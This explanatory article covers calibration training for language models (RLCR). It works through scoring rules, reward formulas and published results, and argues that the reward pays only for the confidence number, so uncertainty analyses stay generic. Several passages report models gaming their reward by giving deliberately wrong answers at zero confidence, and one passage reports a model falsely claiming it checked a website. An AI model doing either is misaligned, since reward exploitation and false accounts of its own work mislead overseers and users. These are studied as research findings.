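# Why language models trained to state calibrated confidence often explain their uncertainty in generic terms

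## How a language model is trained to state its confidence

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It can answer a question and then write a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. This number is the model's stated confidence, and the model generates it as text, just as it generates the answer. A model can write 0.8 after answers that are right 80% of the time or after answers that are right 30% of the time, and a reader can't tell which from a single answer. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it marks 0.8 are right, as are about 30% of those it marks 0.3.

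Since 2024, several research groups have used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to bring models' stated confidence into line with their accuracy. The best-known method comes from MIT and is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model to write its reasoning, then its answer, then a short passage on how the answer might be wrong, and finally a number for its confidence. The passage, called the uncertainty analysis, is step-specific if it names particular steps of the solution and what is doubtful about them, and generic if it points to no particular step. On mathematics, the numbers were fairly well calibrated, but the analyses stayed generic. Nearly all the measurements in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, including every result below, concern the number rather than the quality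 of the text.

### Reinforcement learning on sampled answers

The training loop starts with a question whose answer is known. The model writes several responses, which differ because it draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A program scores each response, and the training algorithm then changes the model's weights slightly to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less probable. The loop repeats over thousands of questions, and the model learns only from its own scored responses, not from worked solutions.

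In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard way of training models to reason, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This works well for accuracy, but it encourages guessing. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer also earns 0 whether the model hedges it or states it with complete certainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing hard exam questions, and argue that both training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Mehul Damani drew the same conclusion about RLVR in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*: "So the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure."

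A raw score does not yet settle how strongly the algorithm should reinforce a response. A score of 1 on a question that the model always gets right is no news, while a 1 on a question that it nearly always gets wrong is worth a great deal. The algorithm needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second neural network of about the same size as the model to predict the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the other responses to the same question as the baseline:

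advantage of a response = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people often run GRPO with far more samples per question than other methods need, because an advantage only measures a response's value relative to the others.

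The basic form of GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether the token belongs to a useful step or a useless one. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, but RLCR builds on the basic form, with 32 responses per question. In RLCR, Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a change they thought might help on examples where the stated confidence is far off. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

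### Measuring a confidence number

Papers on this topic often use three measures of stated confidence. To illustrate them, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states a confidence of 0.9 for five answers, four of which are right, and 0.5 for the other five, two of which are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more. Here the first group has confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, the second confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.4. Both gaps are 0.1, and so is the ECE. (Damani and colleagues sort answers into ten groups.)

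The Brier score for each answer is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.9 scores 0.01, a wrong answer at 0.9 scores 0.81, and any answer at 0.5 scores 0.25. The average over the ten answers is 0.21.

Neither of these directly measures discrimination, which is how well the confidence number separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and the lower in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Random confidence would give 0.5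 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

The measures can come apart. Keep the same ten answers and change only the numbers:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.5 on five | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last row has a perfect ECE, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. A model can achieve this by stating its average accuracy every time, regardless of the solution. The Brier score does reflect the difference, because it combines calibration with discrimination, which is how well the stated confidence separates better answers from worse ones. In the first row, the Brier score of 0.21 is 0.24 (the score for always stating 0.6), minus 0.04 for sorting the answers into a better and a worse group, plus 0.01 for the miscalibration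 of each group. A training signal based on the Brier score therefore rewards discrimination as well as calibration, but it doesn't require the model to give reasons.

### Scores that honest numbers minimise

The practice of squaring the difference comes from the theory of proper scoring rules, which began with weather forecasting. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and he proposed the squared difference in 1950. A rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other probability gives a higher one.

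Squaring the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) gives the model a reason to state its confidence honestly. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. With the squared difference as the penalty, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, which is lower than for any other number; stating 1.0 gives 0.30. With the plain difference, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.30, so training would reward exaggeration.

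Whether a scoring rule is strictly proper or only proper matters for training. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one loss as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on whether the forecast is on the correct side of 0.5, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score, and training on it would not favor either one.

### The RLCR reward

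RLCR adds the Brier score, as a penalty, to the RLVR reward. Write q for the stated confidence, and let "correct" be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

R = correct − (q − correct)²

A right answer gets a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1. A wrong answer gets −q², which falls from 0 to −1 over the same range. A wrong answer therefore never gets a higher reward than a right one. A separate format reward requires the reasoning, answer, analysis and confidence to appear in that order, each between its own markers. The reward formula does not otherwise include the analysis.

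Now let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the right-hand form, the second term is a penalty for misstating the chance of success, and it vanishes only when q = p. Whatever answer the model gives, it therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. These are the two halves of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove.

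For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.49 if the model states 0.7, but 0.45 if it states 0.5 and 0.40 if it states 1.0. A rival answer with a 40% chance gets at most 0.16. The earlier long-shot guess, with its 10% chance, now gets 0.01 if the model states 0.1 and −0.8 if it states 1.0, so the model still gains very slightly by guessing but is now heavily penalized for bluffing.

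The theorem identifies where the reward is highest, but training may not reach that point. MIT EECS writes that the reward structure "guarantees" accurate and well-calibrated models, which is more than the proof shows. Once the model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong. As Damani and colleagues note, the chance p is relative to what a predictor with limited information and computation can work out. Two models can therefore both be calibrated even if one is much better at telling which of its own solutions are right.

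Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues used only this penalty to train a model that RLVR had already made accurate, it began writing empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, which gives a stated confidence q a penalty of −log q if the answer is right and −log(1 − q) if it is wrong. It is strictly proper, but *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) points out that it is unbounded, whereas the Brier score is bounded. If the reward uses the log score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly marked 50%, earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer marked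 0 earns exactly 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more until the chance of being right reaches about 65%. A larger bonus for correctness narrows this range but never eliminates it.

Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test whether training would teach a model to exploit the loophole. The model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options after seeing at most five draws, and it could give an invalid answer with confidence 0. Trained with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, for an accuracy of 0 and an ECE of 0.00. Trained with the Brier score, it kept predicting and reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. But on real factual questions, the log-score version of RLCR showed no sign of collapse and did only slightly worse than the Brier version (59.5% accuracy against 62.1%). *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and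 colleagues, 2026) bases its confidence training on the log score.

### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

Damani and colleagues posted their paper on 22 July 2025, presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2026, and revised it in May 2026. Their main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained one set of models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs placed among several irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained the other set on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error.

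Each model answered questions of the kind it was trained on and out-of-distribution questions, which were of kinds absent from its training. The table compares RLCR with RLVR alone, and with RLVR plus a second model of the same size that only predicts whether the first model's answer is right.

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
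| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | | RLVR + classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| | | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| | | RLVR + classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| | | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| | | RLVR + classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
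| | | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | | RLVR + classifier | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| | | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The main result is the drop in ECE, from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, at about equal accuracy. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about three points. The RLVR row for HotpotQA shows the same pattern as the ten answers all marked 1.0, with no discrimination and an ECE equal to the share of wrong answers. RLVR never trained that model to state a confidence. The researchers obtained one by adding a sentence at the end of its response that asked for it, so the size of the gap partly reflects a comparison between a trained skill and an untrained one, and the classifier is a stronger baseline.

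RLCR beats the classifier on HotpotQA. Its stated confidences spread over the whole scale, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, and accuracy rises with them, so it is not simply stating its average accuracy each time. On mathematics, RLCR and the classifier have the same ECE, but the classifier separates right from wrong solutions distinctly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. The written solutions therefore contain signs of error that a second model can learn to use but that RLCR's stated confidence does not reflect. The analyses are also generic on mathematics, though these figures alone are not enough to establish a connection.

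The basic result also holds for two other small models. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA is 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after RLVR. The gain is smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, at 0.23 compared with 0.36. None of these experiments tests the method on a much larger model.

The "up to 90 percent" cut in calibration error that MIT EECS reports is for HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions the same model's ECE is 0.21, about half of RLVR's 0.46, and Damani and colleagues warn that out-of-distribution error "is often high in an absolute sense". These figures are averages, and results vary widely between datasets. The mathematics-trained RLCR model is overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it is right 12% of the time and has an ECE of 0.54. The HotpotQA-trained model is underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it is right 91% of the time but has an ECE of 0.30. RLVR's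 ECE there is 0.09, but only by luck, because it states near-certainty on everything and nearly all its answers on this set are right. RLCR models may also still assign high confidence to several answers to one question when at most one can be true.

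## What a generic uncertainty analysis looks like

Damani and colleagues report in a single appendix sentence that, on mathematics, training directly with the calibration reward raises that reward, but the analyses remain "qualitatively generic, often lacking reasoning tied to specific solution steps". They say this is why they trained another model, first on a few hundred written examples of step-by-step checking (a supervised warm-up) and then with the same reinforcement learning. They illustrate the difference with both models' responses to one mathematics problem.

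### The film-club problem

Five friends watch superhero films over a summer. Dalton watches 15, Hunter 19, Alex 25, Bella 21 and Chris 11. All five watch 5 films together. Dalton, Hunter and Alex watch 3 more together, and Bella and Chris watch 2 more together. Only one friend watches each of the remaining films. How many different films do they watch in total?

The five totals add up to 91, but this sum counts the shared films more than once. The 5 films that everyone saw are each counted five times, so we subtract 4 × 5 = 20. The trio's 3 films are each counted three times, so we subtract another 2 × 3 = 6, and the pair's 2 films are each counted twice, so we subtract another 2. The answer is 91 − 20 − 6 − 2 = 63. We can check this by adding the films that each friend saw alone (7, 11, 17, 14 and 4, or 53 in all) to the 10 shared films, which also gives 63.

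The RLCR model stops at 91 − 20 = 71. It writes that the trio's films and the pair's films are "already subtracted in the previous step", but that step dealt only with the 5 films that everyone saw. This is the model's only mistake, and its analysis never mentions it. The analysis instead describes the handling of the overlaps as reasonable and attributes the uncertainty to the problem's wording. It suggests that "Every other movie they watched was different" could mean either that the shared films are distinct from each other and from all the rest, or that the films left after removing the overlaps are distinct. The model then states a confidence of 0.6.

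The two readings are compatible, and the count of 63 relies on both. No reading of that sentence would make 71 correct, because if some of the remaining films overlapped too, the total would fall below 63. So the model expressed doubt about something that could not have affected whether its answer was right.

This analysis is generic because it doesn't point to any particular step, but it quotes the problem and sets out alternatives, so someone skimming it might well find it careful. The same kind of analysis might be correct for another problem. In slides from October 2025, Damani and colleagues use the example of Hermione, who signs up for "at least 12 classes", drops 5 and adds 8. The wording is the source of the uncertainty there, because she could have started with 12 classes or 40.

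The model with the supervised warm-up also reaches 71, but then makes a different mistake. It reasons that the trio's 3 films and the pair's 2 films are not among the 5 that everyone saw, and adds them for a total of 76. At the end of its solution, it checks this total and finds it consistent with the problem. Its analysis confirms the sum of 91 and the subtraction of 20, but calls the additions of 3 and 2 "problematic" because the friends' individual totals already include those films. The model gives a confidence of 0.3.

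This analysis is step-specific and finds the faulty steps, but its explanation is only partly right. It places the trio's 3 films in "the group of 5", which contradicts the problem. It implies that the fix is to leave out the two additions, but that would give 71, the other model's wrong answer, because 6 and 2 must also be subtracted. The analysis misses this. The model's answer is 13 too high, while the other model's is 8 too high.

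The penalty for a wrong answer is the square of the stated confidence, however far off the answer is, so the warm-up model loses 0.3² = 0.09 here and the plain RLCR model loses 0.6² = 0.36. The model trained only for correctness (RLVR) does worst. It subtracts the 5 shared films, adds them back, and answers 91 with a stated confidence of 90 out of 100, for which the penalty would be 0.81.

The example also makes the warm-up look somewhat better than it should, because each model analyzed its own solution. One had to identify two subtractions it had skipped, while the other had to identify two additions it had written out, which may be easier. It would be fairer to give both models the same flawed solution.

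### Missing facts and faulty steps

On factual questions, the analyses that Damani and colleagues print address the question more directly. One example is a question about who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, to which the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model answers "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with a confidence of 0.25. Its analysis says that it has no information on the winner and that this name is not well known in oceanography. The RLVR model gives a different wrong name with a confidence of 100 out of 100.

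Another question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The eight paragraphs supplied with it list his films, but the researchers had removed the paragraphs that contained the answer. The RLCR model infers from the French and Italian films that he was French. Its analysis says that the text has no direct information about his nationality and that he might have ties to both countries, and it gives a confidence of 0.4. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so "French" is marked wrong under the exact matching used for this dataset.

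The slides contain a similar sample response about the song Lulu sang at the 1969 Eurovision Song Contest. The answer is "To Sir With Love", with a confidence of 0.3, and the analysis points out that people don't usually associate this song with her Eurovision appearance.

These analyses have flaws too. In the Jerlov example, the model writes that the society's website does not name the winner, but it had not looked at the website. Its reasoning only mentions that it would need to. Still, each analysis identifies the real problem, which is that the model lacks the fact it was asked for.

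A missing fact should be easier to name than a faulty step, because the question itself specifies what is missing. A model asked for someone's nationality can write "there is no direct information about his nationality" by combining a stock phrase with a word from the question. Nothing in the film-club question identifies the faulty step, so the model has to go back through the solution and work out how many times the sum included each group of films. The model has just failed at this counting, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

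The model's reasoning also often mentions the gap before the answer. In the Sernas example, the reasoning already includes the remark that the text gives no direct information about his nationality, and the analysis repeats it. In the Jerlov example, the reasoning already mentions the need to look up the winner. In both cases, the analysis only has to repeat an existing doubt. The film-club solution contains no such doubt. It goes wrong by skipping the subtraction and gives a confident reason for doing so, so an analysis that repeats this reason will also repeat the mistake.

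But the contrast between factual questions and mathematics could also come from the training. Most of the factual training questions had needed paragraphs removed, so "the information is missing" was very often the correct diagnosis. Also, only the instructions for factual questions called for specific uncertainties. A handful of printed examples isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

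Models also don't reliably mention missing information without such training. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on underspecified questions, which leave out what they refer to. Of 471 attempted answers, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption about the missing referent or noted that context was missing. Attempts at these questions were wrong 52% of the time. The count relies on string matching, so it may have missed unusual phrasings, but it suggests that models can fail to mention a gap even when it is easy to name.

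### Four properties of a good analysis

The film-club responses show that an analysis can be "specific" in several senses. It can name a step other than the faulty one. It can name the faulty step but misunderstand the error. It can also get both right while the confidence number is based on something else.

| Property | RLCR model (answer 71) | Model with warm-up (answer 76) |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis names a step | No | Yes, the additions of 3 and 2 |
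| It names the right step | No | Yes |
| It gives the right reason | No | Partly |
| The confidence number depends on it | Unknown | Unknown |

A single response isn't enough to fill in the last row. The warm-up model wrote a harsh analysis and then a low number. It may have lowered its confidence after reading its own criticism, or it may have registered that the solution was shaky before it began the analysis, which could explain both the criticism and the low number. To find out, researchers would have to change the analysis and see whether the number changes with it.

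Language models can write reasons for doubt that have nothing to do with how sure they are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instructed models to explain their answers while mentioning that they were not sure. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose the answer that the two then have the same velocity. Told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving at the same speed but in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. The explanation gives a specific reason for doubt, but the model expressed doubt only because it was instructed to.

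A model's stated confidence may also depend on wording instead of substance. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) broke models' reasoning into short word sequences and used regression to find which ones were associated with high confidence. It then ran a second regression on accuracy to check that these phrases were not simply signs of a correct answer. Certain expressions tended to raise confidence more than they should. The study covered reasoning in general, not uncertainty analyses in particular. If the result carries over, a model could lower its confidence because an analysis sounds doubtful, whether or not the analysis identifies a real fault.

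In the RLCR results on mathematics, the model's stated confidence predicts correctness better than chance, even though its analyses often mention no specific step. This suggests that the confidence can be useful without a step-specific analysis. Some of the information behind it must come from elsewhere, such as the difficulty of the question or the general look of the solution.

### How common are generic analyses?

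The published evidence doesn't show how often the analyses are generic. Damani and colleagues report their own reading of the analyses, and their only indication of frequency is the word "often". They don't say how many analyses they read or how they decided which ones were generic. Their example comes from one problem and one small model, and they chose it to illustrate the point, so it would look the same whether 40% or 95% of the analyses were generic.

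The observation is still credible, because the researchers were criticizing their own method and had presumably read a great many outputs. But it also helped them justify the warm-up. It is best taken as good evidence that the pattern exists and almost no evidence about how common it is.

Later work has tended to measure something easier. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), which presents another way of training calibrated models, analyzes the uncertainty in their reasoning by searching the text for three groups of phrases: self-corrections such as "wait", hedges such as "perhaps", and admissions of ignorance such as "I don't know". The trained model uses these phrases much as the base model does, although the reward has no term for them.

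This measures how often a model sounds uncertain, not whether it has located a problem. In the film-club responses, the generic analysis uses the listed hedge "could be" twice. No listed hedges appear in the step-specific analysis, where the model flatly calls its own additions redundant. The generic analysis therefore counts as more uncertain, even though it misses the mistake.

Hedging is a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and using hedges to tell the two apart gave an AUROC of only 0.56. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) recommends that future work on reasoning tasks evaluate uncertainty at intermediate steps as well as in the final answer. For the film-club problem, that would mean checking whether the model expresses uncertainty at the line where it skips the subtraction.

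### Effects on readers

Whether generic text beside a well-calibrated confidence number is harmless depends on how readers use the text.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all old by now. With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.6). The models' internal probabilities separated them much better (about 0.75 to 0.78), so the models had useful information about their own reliability that the explanations failed to convey.

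The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence, and people's judgments improved when the researchers selected cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In a generic analysis, an honest statement of how sure the model is can therefore help readers, but several sentences of explanation around it may only make the answer more convincing.

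*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a newer experiment that is closer to the case of mathematics. High-school graduates were given difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. They knew some of the science but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

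| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Only arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones. This is encouraging for uncertainty analyses, which are meant to supply the case against an answer. But with only 25 people in each group, each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to what helped them, since they most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful, and it had the highest acceptance rate for wrong answers.

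That finding complicates a common argument for explaining uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) recommends that models explain why they are uncertain to increase trust. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) cites a study in which people found such explanations more helpful than a verdict and a number alone. But trust and perceived helpfulness can rise without people getting better at spotting wrong answers.

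The placement of hedges also matters. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the turns of a collaborative task that were wrong. People's acceptance of these turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns stayed about the same. In practice, a system has no record of which turns are wrong. When the paper instead placed hedges using a measure of the system's own uncertainty, some were misplaced, and these also lowered people's estimates of correctness.

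These experiments all vary how much doubt people see or which answers it accompanies, but none compares a generic analysis with a step-specific one for the same solution. The film-club problem suggests what such a test might find. A reader who learns that the additions of 3 and 2 are suspect can check two lines of arithmetic, while one who learns that the wording may be ambiguous will reread the question, even though it is clear.

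## What the calibration reward pays for

The RLCR model received a reward of −0.36 on the film-club problem because its answer was wrong and its stated confidence was 0.6. If its analysis had named the two subtractions that the solution skipped, but its stated confidence had stayed at 0.6, the reward would still have been −0.36. If the better analysis had led the model to state 0.1 instead, the reward would have been −0.01. A better analysis can therefore raise the reward only by changing the stated confidence.

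### A reward made of two functions

This holds for a whole class of rewards, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, define as pairs of functions of the stated confidence c. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong answer earns g(c). For RLCR,

f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c²

Nothing else about the response enters the formula, whatever f and g are.

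Some pairs give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. To rule these out, Tan and colleagues require that f rises with c and g falls, that reporting honest confidence maximizes expected reward, and that this maximum rises with the answer's chance of being right. They prove that a slightly weaker version of these requirements is equivalent to two conditions on f, g and their slopes f′ and g′. The ratios f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c must be equal and never positive, and f must not start below g as c approaches 0. RLCR meets both conditions because both ratios are −2 everywhere and both functions start at 0. If we double the weight of the Brier penalty, the ratios are still equal, but f starts at −1 and g at 0. A model whose best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right then gets a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

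Small models do exploit this loophole. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. With the doubled penalty, accuracy was 9.6% on the hard questions and 53.0% on the easy ones, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% after training for correctness alone. The model gave up mainly where it expected to fail. With RLCR's own weighting, accuracy stayed at 20.3% and 63.2%. The log score plus a bonus of 1 for a right answer did worst, with 2.0% on the hard questions. The log-score version of RLCR showed no such collapse on factual questions, so models can exploit the loophole outside toy tasks but don't always do so.

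The same class of rewards can also be described in terms of exams, which makes it easier to see what a designer can adjust. Kalai and colleagues propose an exam with a threshold t, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Tan and colleagues show that every reward that passes their test is a weighted sum of such exams, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Stating a confidence of c amounts to answering in every exam whose threshold is below c and abstaining in the rest. RLCR gives the exam with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t). Other weights penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily, but no choice of weights includes the analysis in the reward. In the experiments, the trained models mostly leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as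 expected from the weights.

RLCR's format reward only checks that an analysis is present, so it doesn't fill this gap. Damani and colleagues give it the same weight as the calibration reward, but "There may be errors in the calculation" satisfies the format reward as well as a line-by-line check does. For mathematics, they also tried the longer instructions from the factual questions, which ask for specific uncertainties. They found no additional benefit, though they don't say how they measured it, and used a short version that only asks the model to reason about its uncertainty. However they measured it, training doesn't reinforce following an instruction unless following it changes the reward.

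### Reliability, resolution and base uncertainty

If only the number counts, what does it take to earn more with it? Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the standard answer, which Murphy derived for weather forecasts in 1973. Sort the answers into groups with the same stated confidence. For each group, let w be its share of all answers, c its stated confidence and a its accuracy, and let A be the accuracy over all answers. Within a group, the average penalty is

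a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Averaging over the groups and rearranging the last term gives

Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − A)² + A(1 − A)

The first sum, reliability, measures how far the stated numbers are from the accuracies of their groups, so despite its name, a lower value is better. The second sum, resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and a higher value is better. The last term, the base uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy, A. A model that states A every time has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score equals the base uncertainty.

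*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives another interpretation of resolution, as the variance of the stated confidences after each is replaced by the accuracy of its group. Resolution can therefore be computed from a list of confidences and outcomes, without any of the text.

RLCR's average reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, so the decomposition turns it into

average reward = A² + resolution − reliability

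A model can raise its reward by getting more answers right, by better distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, or by matching its stated confidence more closely to its accuracy.

Take 100 solutions of which 70 are right. A model that always states 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.21. Now suppose the model has some check that flags 20 of the 30 wrong solutions, and also 7 of the 70 right ones by mistake. Of the 27 flagged solutions, 7 are right, or 25.9%. Of the other 73, 63 are right, or 86.3%. If the model states these two accuracies as its confidence, the resolution is

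0.27 × (0.259 − 0.7)² + 0.73 × (0.863 − 0.7)² ≈ 0.072

| | Always 0.7 | 0.259 if flagged, 0.863 if not |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.138 |
| Average RLCR reward | 0.490 | 0.562 |

The check raises the reward by 0.072 per solution but leaves ECE unchanged. Any process that flags the same 27 solutions would get the same reward. The model might go through its solution line by line and write down what is doubtful. Or it might detect a pattern in its activations that tends to accompany shaky solutions, write a few sentences of generic caution, and state a confidence of 0.259.

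Such unwritten cues do exist. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that a representation of confidence forms in the model's activations just after the answer and contributes to the number the model later states. A linear readout at that position explains about 75% of the variance in that number, compared with about 20% just before the answer. But activations that predict stated confidence may predict correctness poorly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. A cue that weak would increase the reward much less than the check in the example. Neither result comes from RLCR models, so the quality of the cues available to those models is unknown.

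Switching to another scoring rule would not improve the explanations either. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that strictly proper scores in general split into parts for reliability and resolution. A different score changes how much each part counts.

### How much of the gain needs sorting

The table applies the same arithmetic to published results. It compares the Brier scores that Damani and colleagues report with the score each model would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. The reported scores have two decimals, so the difference between the two scores is accurate to about 0.005.

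| Test set | Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating the accuracy | Gain from sorting, less miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.233 | −0.137 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.235 | 0.025 |
| Big-Math | RLVR | 68.8% | 0.32 | 0.215 | −0.105 |
| Big-Math | RLVR + classifier | 68.8% | 0.16 | 0.215 | 0.055 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.215 | 0.035 |

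On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score is 0.16 lower than RLVR's. A model could get nearly 0.14 of that improvement by stating a confidence of 0.63 after every answer. On Big-Math, the collection that supplied the mathematics training problems, RLCR's score is 0.14 lower, and a constant confidence would get about 0.105 of that. So a model could get most of the improvement without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR does distinguish them to some extent, but this accounts for only about 15% of its gain on HotpotQA and 25% on Big-Math.

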